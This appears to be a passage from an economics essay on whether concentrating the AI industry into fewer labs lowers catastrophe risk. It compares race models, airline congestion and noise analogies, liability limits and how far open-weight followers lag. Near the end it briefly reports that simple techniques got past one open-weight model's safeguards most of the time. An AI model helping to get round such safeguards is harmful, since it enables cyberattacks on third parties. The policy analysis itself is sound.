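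When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader can take precautions up to the size of its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 20 percent, while a lead of 0.5 or more allows full safety. Adding teams is dangerous because it tends to bring the top two closer together. A merger between the fourth- and fifth-placed teams would not change the risk unless it created a new contender for the top. A merger that turned a clear lead into an even contest would raise the risk, even though it reduced the number of teams.

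### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues warned that more information usually makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the warning about public information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model works much like the earlier one, except that two states compete for a military technology and luck can let the trailing state win.

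A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a competitor's chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a competitor whose score is 0.1 higher has a 65 percent chance of winning, and one whose score is 0.5 higher has a 95 percent chance. In the paper's main example, letting both sides know each other's capability is riskier than secrecy when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below that.

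Public information can lower or raise the risk, because competitors feel less pressure to race when they learn they are far apart but cut back on safety when they learn they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the second case with the space race. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave speed little priority until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. It then revived its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.

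The same reasoning applies to a concentrated AI industry. If two labs remain and both know they are nearly even, having so few labs does little to protect against racing. If both know that one is far ahead, the race may be fairly calm. The HHI would capture only part of this difference, because labs with similar market shares can be far apart in capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because a competitor cares less about a disaster that spoils a rival's victory than about one that spoils its own. Suppose each competitor values its rival's success a tenth as much as its own, and the winner and loser affect safety equally. If neither knows its own capability, each chooses 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions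 counted, unless it would have chosen full safety in that case.

A laggard might slow down because it has little chance of winning, but it may also take fewer precautions, and its AI could still do harm. Polborn is more optimistic about losing labs because, in that model, a lab that goes further than its rivals faces the full increase in danger itself, whoever wins.

### When holding back protects nobody

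In all these models, a lab has some reason to fear the catastrophe it might cause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which that fear does not affect the choice to go first. Two players, which Tan treats as countries, each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. If deployment goes wrong, both suffer the same loss.

Let *V* be the value of AGI, *p* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the loss that a catastrophe imposes on each player. The second player gets a fraction *S* of the value if all goes well. The expected payoffs are

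first: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

second: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines. It cancels when a player compares them, so going first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*p*].

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the second player gets 10 percent of its value. Each player wants to go first if AGI is worth at least $15.6 billion, whether a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion or $1 trillion. But deployment breaks even only if AGI is worth $41.7 billion in the first case and $292 billion in the second. Tan calls the range between $15.6 billion and the break-even value the "suicide region", where a player expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting the other go first.

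Each of the two players bears half of the total loss from a catastrophe, but that loss doesn't affect its decision because it expects to suffer the loss whatever it decides. This directly challenges the idea that large labs will be careful because they have a lot to lose.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to attack. In the AGI race, waiting brings no such safety if the rival will deploy anyway.

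The argument depends largely on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If there is even a small chance that the other will hold back too, the size of a possible catastrophe affects which choice is better. Suppose AGI is worth $30 billion and that chance is 10 percent, in which case neither player gains or loses anything. If a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion, deploying first has the smaller expected loss, $8.4 billion against $15.8 billion. If it would cost each $1 trillion, holding back is better, with an expected loss of $178 billion against $188 billion.

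Having fewer labs could make each lab's restraint more likely to prevent deployment. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of holding back, a lab's restraint would prevent deployment 80 percent of the time with one rival, but only 41 percent of the time with four. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that watch each other can likewise both pause while their capabilities are not too far above the safety threshold. Tan's result applies best when a player thinks the race can no longer be stopped.

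Tan also shows how concern about catastrophe can speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent, going first reduces the perceived risk by 5 percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of $100 billion, that reduction adds $5 billion to the perceived benefit of going first. If the loss would be $1 trillion, it adds $50 billion. Both players can reason this way, although they can't both be right about who is safer.

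### Why five to two differs from two to one

The models differ most in how they treat a losing lab's carelessness. If *N* equal labs compete and each one's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to the others, a given small step towards recklessness raises a lab's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two labs and 0.16 with five.

If the step endangers the lab no matter who wins, as in Polborn's model, the expected harm to the lab stays about the same as the industry grows from two labs to five, and the temptation falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If the step is dangerous only when the lab wins, the expected harm is proportional to 1/*N*. Dividing the gain by this harm gives (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the temptation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over the same range. With one lab, the temptation is zero in both cases.

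The table compares the models' assumptions. Its fixed-pool figures come from the invented example above, and its Polborn figures use *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3.

| Model | Total resources as labs are added | Loss that a lab counts | Gain in the chance of winning from a small step | Whose safety decides | Risk with five, two and one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A fixed pool, divided among more labs | Its own loss, but not its rivals' | Depends on its share of total speed | The first lab to arrive | 28%, 21%, 12% |
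| Polborn | No budget, since restrictions cost nothing directly | Its own loss in full, whatever the number of labs | Falls with more than two labs | The least careful lab | 4.5%, 6.7%, about 0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No budget, but each team adds another draw of capability | Harm from its own carelessness only if it wins | Unchanged if teams know nobody's capability; otherwise depends on their capabilities | The winner | 44%, 19%, 0% if teams know only their own capability and μ = 2; 1.3%, 3.0%, 0% if μ = 5 |
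| Tan | Not included | None in the choice to go first | Going first wins the larger share | The first to deploy | Two players only |

These differences make it hard to predict how merging five labs into two would affect the risk. The merger would reduce the risk if the labs divide a fixed pool of resources, or if each lab adds its own chance of failure. It could increase the risk if all labs face one common limit, or if it creates two evenly matched rivals. Competition also has opposing effects on when firms deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can lead firms to deploy too early or to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments.

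Moving from two labs to one is different because it removes the rival, and a single lab is the safest case in every model that covers one. But some of that benefit appears only because the models leave out other reasons to hurry. In Polborn's model, a more powerful AI is useful only for beating rivals. Suppose instead that a lone lab's profit grows in proportion to its AI's power, and that the chance of catastrophe does too, reaching certainty when the lab drops all restrictions. If an unrestricted AI would earn three times what the lab would otherwise be worth, the lab would accept a 33 percent chance of catastrophe even without a rival. If it would earn only a tenth as much, the lab would take no risk. A monopoly lab is therefore safe only if it values the extra profit much less than it fears the catastrophe.

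## Harm to people outside the industry

A monopoly lab has no rival to beat, but it can still harm people outside the industry. When two labs merge, the merged firm bears the losses that each used to impose on the other, but it still doesn't bear the public's losses. Suppose a disaster would cost three equal labs $300 billion in total and everyone else $3 trillion. Each lab would bear $100 billion of the $3.3 trillion, or 3 percent. A monopoly would bear $300 billion, or 9 percent. Mergers between labs can't raise that share above 9 percent, because the rest of the loss falls on people outside the industry.

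### Airline passengers and airport neighbours

Airports harm both passengers and people outside the industry. Delays lower the fares airlines can charge passengers, but someone who lives under the flight path may never fly, in which case the airline loses no fare revenue by harming them.

Aircraft noise does substantial harm to people who live near airports. *Planes Overhead* (Allroggen, Hansman and colleagues, 2026) studied house sales around the Boston, Chicago and Seattle airports, where new navigation methods and runways had changed the flight paths. One extra decibel of average noise lowered house prices by 0.6 to 1 percent. The average household would pay $104 a year in Chicago and $221 in Seattle for one decibel less. The New Economics Foundation's *Aircraft noise more damaging to wellbeing than previously thought* (2026) puts the cost of compensating people around Heathrow at £500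 million a year for daytime noise and £1.1 billion for night noise. It estimates that the airport offers insulation to fewer than 50,000 of the more than 650,000 residents affected.

A large airline should pay a lower congestion toll per flight than a small one, but the same tax per unit of noise. Brueckner and Girvin (2006), in *Airport Noise Regulation, Airline Service Quality, and Social Welfare*, model two airlines that each carry half the traffic and choose their fares, their number of flights and how quiet their planes are. If the airlines make all these choices at once, the best tax on a unit of noise equals the full damage it does. Under the share rule, which reduces an airline's congestion toll by its share of traffic, the same airlines would owe only half the delay cost of each flight. The best noise tax is lower if the airlines set their schedules before their fares, because they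 then schedule too few flights, but they still bear none of the noise damage themselves.

Suppose each flight also does $1,000 of noise damage at the airport where one carrier has 60 percent of the flights and another has 40 percent. The larger carrier ignores $2,000 of delay and $1,000 of noise for each flight it adds. If the two carriers merge, the merged carrier takes all of the delay into account but still ignores the $1,000 of noise.

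Residents who have restrained airlines have mostly done so through politics. Brueckner and Girvin report that noise concerns in Newport Beach, a wealthy Californian community, limited the number of daily flights at nearby John Wayne Airport.

Many of the harms that people fear from AI may fall on people who are not customers of any lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

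### When a monopoly releases AI too early

A monopoly also ignores some of its product's benefits, so ignoring part of the harm doesn't always make it reckless. Choi and colleagues work out when the two omissions cancel out. In their model, a single firm has an AI system that may be unsafe. The firm can release the system immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, and withdraw it after one period if it isn't. Or the firm can test the system in the first period and release it in the second, but tests catch only some unsafe systems.

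The firm weighs its profit against its liability, meaning what it would have to pay if the system proved unsafe. Society weighs the firm's profit plus the consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to customers beyond the price they pay, against the whole harm. The firm's timing is right for society only if

uncovered harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit,

where the uncovered harm is the part the firm doesn't pay for.

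Suppose the firm's profit is 10, the consumer surplus is 20 and the firm's liability is 5. Consumer surplus is twice the profit, so the firm weighs benefit and harm in the right proportion if the uncovered harm is twice the liability, or 10. It then gets a third of the total benefit (10 of 30) and bears a third of the total harm (5 of 15). If the total harm is instead 100, the uncovered harm is 95, or 19 times the liability, and the firm releases too early even though it has no rival.

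The error can be large. Suppose that tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems and that both periods count equally. With a harm of 100, the best choice for society depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe:

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Best for society | What the monopoly does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27% | Release at once | Releases at once |
| 27% to 60% | Test first, release if it passes | Releases at once |
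| 60% to 71% | Never release | Releases at once |
| 71% to 91% | Never release | Tests first, releases if it passes |
| Above 91% | Never release | Never releases |

At a 40 percent chance, skipping the test raises the firm's expected profit from 5.6 to 10 but turns society's expected gain of 10 into an expected loss of 4.

A liability of 33 would correct the monopoly's timing. Making it pay for all the harm would be too much, because it collects only a third of the benefit. If the harm were only 10 and the liability still 5, the monopoly would be too slow to release. A monopoly's timing therefore depends on how its share of the harm compares with its share of the benefit. For catastrophic risks, its share of the harm is likely to be much smaller.

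### Two firms that race or wait for each other

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm and compare the release dates the two firms choose when competing with the dates they would choose together to maximize their joint profit. Competition can make them release earlier or later than those joint dates.

Competing firms release too early when moving first pays well. Suppose each firm's system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. Serving the whole market earns 10 per period if the system is safe and loses 10 if it isn't, so releasing an untested system loses 1 on average in the first period. If tests catch every unsafe system, firms acting together would wait for the results. But suppose the first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market in the second period instead of half. This advantage matters only if both systems are safe, because otherwise at most one firm remains.

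If the two systems share all their flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time, and the advantage is worth 1.35 on average. That is more than the expected loss of 1, so each firm releases an untested system whatever the other does. If their flaws are unrelated, both are safe 20 percent of the time, and the advantage is worth 0.6 on average. Each firm then waits if it expects its rival to wait, but releases if it expects its rival to release, because two firms that share the market also share the expected loss, which is then only 0.5 each. Choi and colleagues call this second kind of race "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out.

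Similar technology can also have the opposite effect, because one firm's release then shows the other whether its own system is safe. Suppose that the two systems share all their flaws and have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems and that the first firm to release keeps only 60 percent of the market. The firm that releases first expects to earn 0.4, and the one that waits expects 1.6. If neither releases early, each expects 0.9. Neither will therefore go first, although their joint profit would be slightly higher if one did.

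This hesitation costs the firms money but may benefit the public. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe system does enough harm, and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when nobody releases early. With a harm of 100 and a consumer surplus of 20, an early release in this example would leave society 36 worse off on average, compared with 10 if both firms tested first. A merger would not bring the release forward here, because a single firm with the same test would expect to earn 2.8 by waiting and 2 by releasing at once. The higher joint profit from an early release depends on the two firms coordinating their dates while keeping their test results secret from each other.

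Better tests can make either problem more or less likely. They give the firms less reason to wait for a rival's experience but more reason to wait for the test results. The chance that the systems are unsafe has a clearer effect. As it rises, the firms first race, then wait for each other, and finally reach a point where neither would release early even if they acted together. When the liability equals the profit and the periods count equally, this last stage begins when the chance is about 73 percent.

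A merger would end the race in the first example, since a single firm would wait for the test, but it would not change how much of the harm the firm pays for. A merged firm with a liability of 5 and a potential harm of 100 would still release too early whenever the chance of failure was high enough for society to prefer testing but too low for the firm to.

### How much of the loss a monopoly would remove

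Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, divides the loss to society into a part that exists under monopoly and a part that competition adds. In Qi's model, an AI system becomes both better and safer the longer a firm works on it. A monopoly releases it when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in profit. With two firms, the first to release gets 70 percent of the market, so each tries to get ahead of the other. The firms pay for none of the harm. If the model's unit of time is a year, Qi's main numbers give these results:

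| | Time of release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | 0.38 years | −0.587 |
| Monopoly | 2.40 years | 0.702 |
| Best for society | 2.64 years | 0.705 |

The loss is 0.003 under monopoly, and competition adds another 1.289. On these numbers, replacing competition with a monopoly would remove over 99 percent of the loss, even though the monopoly would bear none of the harm.

This result depends on Qi's assumption that the same improvements make a system both sellable and safe. The harm starts at 1 and falls below 0.01 by the time the monopoly wants to release, so the monopoly has little harm left to ignore. In reality, a model can be good enough to sell long before it is safe for outsiders. If the harm faded a tenth as fast and nothing else changed, the monopoly would still release after 2.4 years, but the best release time for society would be after about nine years. By Qi's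 formulas, 30 percent of the loss would then remain under monopoly.

Qi also finds that more firms mean earlier releases. Adding a third firm to a market of two would move the release from 0.38 to 0.17 years, assuming the first firm still gets 70 percent of the market and the others divide the rest. Qi calls this a "concentration paradox" because breaking up a market to promote competition could make releases less safe.

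Making firms pay for the harm doesn't end the race either. If the two competing firms in Qi's model had to pay for all of it, they would still release far too early, after 0.78 years, because the first to release would get most of the market. In this model, as in that of Choi and colleagues, ending the race and making firms pay for public harm are separate tasks.

### When the damage exceeds what a lab can pay

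The law already makes labs liable for some of the harm they do to outsiders. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, a developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are customers. If its negligence causes physical injury or property damage, the victims can sue.

But a company can't pay more than it has, and limited liability means that its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the damages it owes. Lawfare compares the scale of a possible AI disaster to that of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The victims bear whatever losses the company can't cover (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

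A merger raises the limit because the merged company has more to lose. The table compares a lab worth $500 billion with a company formed by merging three such labs, assuming courts hold each company liable for all the harm.

| Harm to the public | Part that one lab could pay | Part that the merged lab could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | All | All |
| $1 trillion | Half | All |
| $16 trillion | 3% | 9% |

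The merger makes no difference for the smallest disaster, since each lab could already pay for the damage, and the most difference for disasters that would bankrupt one lab but not three together. For the largest, the merged company would still not pay for most of the damage. It may also stand to earn three times as much by hurrying. If so, having more to lose doesn't make it more careful than a single lab about a disaster that would bankrupt either one, for the same reason that it doesn't slow a lab in Gan's model.

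The limit also weakens the incentive to make disasters smaller. A precaution that would reduce the harm from $16 trillion to $2 trillion is worth nothing to a lab with $500 billion, because the lab would lose everything in either case. The lab still has a reason to make the disaster less likely, but only as much reason as it would have if the disaster did $500 billion of harm.

A stricter law can't remove this limit. In the example with a profit of 10 and a consumer surplus of 20, the right liability is always a third of the harm. If the harm is 1,000, the company should be liable for 333, but it can't pay that if it has only 50.

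*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability find strong signs that the limit affects companies' behaviour. For companies with large assets, the limit matters only in large catastrophes, but those are the concern here. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel blame this kind of gap for how little AI labs spend on safety. They say the labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe, because the labs keep the rewards while "socializing the gravest tail risks".

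In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that nobody could sue in the worst cases, including human extinction and any disaster that stops the courts from working. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

### If the developers would die too

One reply is that the threat of lawsuits isn't needed to deter labs from risking an extinction-level disaster, because the people who run them would die along with everyone else. They do have a strong personal reason to avoid such a disaster. If a lab's leaders thought a release had a 50 percent chance of killing them, most would presumably refuse to go ahead, regardless of legal liability.

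Founders' own deaths would be a tiny part of the harm from human extinction. Suppose that hurrying would add a 0.1 percent chance of extinction and make a founder $10 billion richer. Even a founder who valued their own survival at $1 trillion would count an expected loss of only $1 billion, and would hurry. If the world's eight billion people valued their lives at just $100,000 each, their expected loss would be $800 billion. Fear of death is therefore a better protection against large, obvious risks than against small increases in risk, even when the expected loss to everyone else far exceeds the founder's gain.

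The condition that Choi and colleagues derive for a firm helps explain why. A founder who bears a tiny share of the harm could still choose well if their share of the benefit were equally tiny. But a founder who owns a tenth of a lab whose profit is a third of the total benefit gets about 3 percent of the benefit, while their own death, as one of eight billion, would be a far smaller share of the harm.

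Lab leaders' fear for their own lives does not give them more reason for care when there are fewer labs, because each leader's own life is at stake however many labs there are. If the fear is more effective in a concentrated industry, it is probably because labs have fewer rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough rivals, firms keep racing even when they expect the result to leave them worse off.

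Some founders may also care about the public for moral reasons. A monopoly would give them more freedom to act on that concern, but it would also give a reckless founder more freedom to be reckless.

The reply is weakest for disasters that fall short of extinction. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed what the company or any plausible insurance policy could pay, so the company would probably go bankrupt. Its owners would lose their shares but keep their other wealth. If the deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, each founder would have a one in 8,000 chance of dying.

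## Smaller competitors that fill the gap a leader leaves

A lab that would lose a great deal in a catastrophe can still gain nothing from holding back if smaller competitors would do whatever it declined to do. Daniel raised this objection to the airport result in his 1995 study of Minneapolis–St. Paul, where Northwest had its hub. If Northwest dropped a flight from a busy period, another carrier would add one, and the queue would be just as long.

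A hub airline that took its own delays into account would keep its banks of flights fairly flat, as Brueckner explains in his lecture slides. Daniel found that the banks at Minneapolis–St. Paul were too sharply peaked to fit this pattern. He calculated that congestion tolls there would provide as much relief as a 30 percent increase in the airport's capacity.

### When small airlines refill the peak

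Brueckner and Van Dender put Daniel's argument into the same simple model that produces the share rule. The large airline becomes a leader that foresees how other carriers will respond. Suppose that for every flight the leader drops, the others add ρ (rho) flights. In the earlier notation, one more flight changes the leader's profit by

*v* − *c*(*F*) − (1 − ρ)*f*₁*c*′(*F*).

The last term is the delay to the leader's own planes. A Cournot airline expects its rivals not to respond, so ρ is 0 and the whole term counts.

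If the other carriers are a competitive fringe, they add flights as long as a flight earns more than its congestion cost, until *v* = *c*(*F*). That equation fixes the total number of flights. If the leader drops one, the fringe adds one to restore the total, so ρ equals 1 and the last term is zero. The leader then counts none of the delay it imposes on its own flights, even if it operates 70 percent of all flights.

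In the earlier example, a flight earned $10,000 before congestion, and each flight added $100 to every flight's congestion cost. A fringe of small carriers would add flights until the airport had 100, at which point each flight's congestion cost would equal its earnings. Suppose the hub airline has 40 of those flights and drops ten. If nobody replaced them, the congestion cost per flight would fall to $9,000, and the airline would earn $1,000 on each of its remaining 30 flights, or $30,000 in all. But the small carriers can also earn $1,000 by adding a flight, so they add ten, which returns the congestion cost to $10,000 and leaves the hub airline with no profit.

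A single large rival would fill only part of the gap, because it cares about delays to its own planes. With a linear congestion cost, it adds one flight for every two the leader drops. The leader ends up with 50 flights and the follower with 25, compared with 33 each when neither anticipates the other. The leader's ability to foresee its rival's response therefore adds as much congestion as a third equal Cournot airline would, since the total is 75 flights in both cases.

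A fringe of smaller airlines also takes away the leader's power over fares, because dropping flights can't make seats scarce if other airlines supply them instead. This undercuts Vipra and Korinek's suggestion that a monopolist's tendency to restrict output could be useful when AI does harm, since total output falls only if no one else makes up the difference.

Brueckner and Van Dender show that the result also holds when two or three large airlines, rather than one, face a fringe of small carriers, a situation they think may describe Boston and LaGuardia. Under the share rule, each of three equal airlines would take into account a third of the delay it causes, but it would ignore all of that delay if small carriers stood ready to fill every gap.

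### Airlines that passengers don't treat as the same

The full offset depends on passengers not caring which airline they fly. Brueckner and Van Dender next suppose that the fringe sells to different passengers, so that it has to lower its fares to fill additional planes. Say that each flight the fringe adds reduces what all fringe flights earn by $50, on top of the $100 in congestion. The fringe then adds two flights for every three the leader drops, since

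ρ = 100 / (100 + 50) = 2/3.

If the leader drops three flights and smaller airlines add two, the queue is one flight shorter, and each of the leader's remaining flights saves $100 instead of $300. The leader therefore counts a third of the delay to its own planes. If it has 60 percent of the flights at the airport, it counts 0.6 × 1/3, or 20 percent, of the total damage, instead of the 60 percent that the share rule predicts.

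Van Dender (2007), in *Market structure and internalization of congestion in air transportation*, finds the same fraction in a model with two leading airlines and low-cost competitors such as Southwest. The leaders ignore more of their own delay when the runway clogs more easily and when the competitors' passengers respond more strongly to price. Van Dender adds that airlines need gates as well as runways, and that a dominant airline can often influence who gets the gates. A small carrier with no gate at 8 a.m. can't replace a flight that the dominant airline gives up at that time.

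Brueckner and Van Dender expect a large offset because they think airline seats are close to a commodity, though frequent-flier programmes create some loyalty. They are less sure that the fringe the theory needs exists, with carriers too small to care about the queue but numerous enough to refill it. Such a fringe is more plausible because a fringe carrier at one hub can be a large airline elsewhere. According to Silva and colleagues, Daniel and Harback found that a model of a leader with a fringe best fits the queues at most American hubs. But Mayer and Sinai found that the other airlines at hubs keep steady schedules, which is evidence against this model.

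Silva and colleagues also find that a rule on the small competitors can restore the leader's incentive to limit congestion. If the airport charges the small carriers the full congestion toll, they no longer rush to fill the gap the leader leaves, so the leader has reason to count all the delay it causes itself. It then needs to pay only for the delay it causes the others.

### The offset rate

The same quantity can be defined for AI. Suppose a leading lab makes its own project less dangerous by slowing down or withholding a model. The offset rate is the fraction of the removed risk that other developers add back because of the leader's restraint. If the leader removes one percentage point of catastrophe risk and other developers add back 0.6 points, the offset rate is 0.6 and total risk falls by 0.4 points.

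Let *R* be the risk the leader forgoes, *L* what it would lose in a catastrophe and *C* what restraint costs it. Holding back pays if

(1 − ρ)*RL* > *C*.

Take a lab worth $500 billion that could forgo one percentage point of risk at a cost of $2 billion.

| Offset rate | Fall in total risk | Expected loss the lab avoids | Net gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.3 points | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
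| 0 | 1 point | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 0.6 | 0.4 points | $2 billion | $0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 points | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 1 | 0 | $0 | −$2 billion |

A merger that doubled *L* while leaving *C* unchanged would make restraint worthwhile up to an offset rate of 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the merger also doubled *C*, what the lab stands to lose by waiting, the threshold would stay at 0.6. At an offset rate of 1, a larger lab has no more reason for care than a smaller one.

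The public also gets nothing from restraint at a rate of 1, so a lab that carries on is not ignoring a benefit to others. Above 1, restraint does harm, which could happen if a careful lab's customers moved to a careless one. A negative rate means the other labs slow down too. In Gan's three-lab model, the rate is about −0.3 when one lab almost stops, though that lab achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule could. But the model's three labs are equals, and it includes no fringe of smaller competitors.

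### Copying a capability and reaching it first

Some followers mostly replicate what a leading lab has already shown to be possible, while others could reach the next capability without a leader. This difference matters most when a leader stops developing.

Suppose a leader pauses for 12 months when its nearest follower is three months behind. If the follower can only copy, it soon runs out of things to copy, so every later capability arrives a year late and the follower offsets none of the delay. A follower that can advance the frontier itself catches up after three months and keeps going, so the pause delays later capabilities by only three months. That follower offsets the other nine months, or 75 percent of the delay. In general, if the leader is *T* months ahead and pauses for *P* months, where *P* is greater than *T*, an independent follower offsets 1 − *T*/*P* of the delay. A pause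 shorter than the lead isn't offset, but the leader gives up part of its lead.

These are fractions of a delay, not of catastrophe risk. The two can differ because the follower may be less careful than the leader, or because the leader may use the three months to learn something that makes both of them safer.

A lab can also show restraint by limiting who can use a dangerous capability it has already built, but a competitor can undo this just by copying the capability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Within five months, the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques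 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic's restraint still helped, because defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 can't exploit a flaw that someone has already repaired. The offset rate for this danger was low for five months and then rose sharply. The benefit of a leader withholding a capability therefore depends on how long the followers take to catch up and on what others do in the meantime.

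A developer that trails the leaders overall can still pass them in a narrow area it chooses to work on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately added training data and exercises that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and that GLM-5.3 outperformed every other model on one test, CyberBench.

### How far behind the followers are

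Open-weight developers are the closest thing in AI to a competitive fringe. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes their market as far more crowded than the market for closed models, where it counts four substantial providers. The large labs also compete with each other, and a lab nearly as strong as the leader can fill a gap sooner than any open-weight developer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows each day until a better open model appears.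 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber abilities closed models had more than half a year earlier. The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private tests.

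| Measurement | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo on the same index (Raschka) | 6 months |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, average (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber tests (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

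The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, because a developer can't tune a model to questions it has never seen. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. For a danger that arises inside a lab, such as the loss of control in Gan's model, the relevant lead is measured from those private models and could be months longer.

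A model can be slightly behind overall but far behind in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when Moonshot released it. In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models gave it 41 hacking tasks. It never achieved the most severe kind of attack, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

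The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a possible explanation. If a leader's model refuses to write attacks, its answers contain few attacks to learn from, so a follower that relies on copying would fall behind in the area where the leader is careful. If so, the advantage didn't last, because by October K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, up from 33 percent for K3.

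These lags don't show how easily one model can replace another. Interconnects points out that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while an open model is much cheaper for any task it has learned to do. Customers with hard problems therefore treat open models as poor substitutes, which partly protects the leading labs' profits. But a criminal who needs working attack code will use any model that can write it, so the offset rate for misuse may be close to 1 even when followers take few of the leader's paying customers.

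### What it takes to enter

Smaller airlines at an airport already have planes. In AI, how far smaller developers can expand depends partly on whether progress comes from computing power, which is expensive, or from better methods, which can spread. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how developers design and train models, has contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

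Improving methods make entry look easier than the leading labs' spending suggests. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, then two years from now a follower that had learned them could use 10²⁵ operations to reproduce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ today.

A follower may also discover the methods itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made many of them with only eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. But for the improvements that needed a lot of computing power, the amount doubled every year.

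A lab can invent a method with little computing power and still need much more to get the full benefit from it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. With about 10¹⁵ training operations, replacing an older design with a Transformer helped as much as having six times the computing power. The gain was equivalent to 28 times the computing power with 10¹⁷ operations, and to an estimated 91 times at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. A small lab with the same knowledge as a large one would therefore benefit less from it.

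Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better methods takes many experiments. Falling costs therefore probably help followers replicate existing capabilities more than reach new ones. Chips also resemble Van Dender's airport gates, because a follower can't expand into the gap a leader leaves without them. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that governments recognize this bottleneck and that developers can sometimes get around it.

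### When rivals slow down instead

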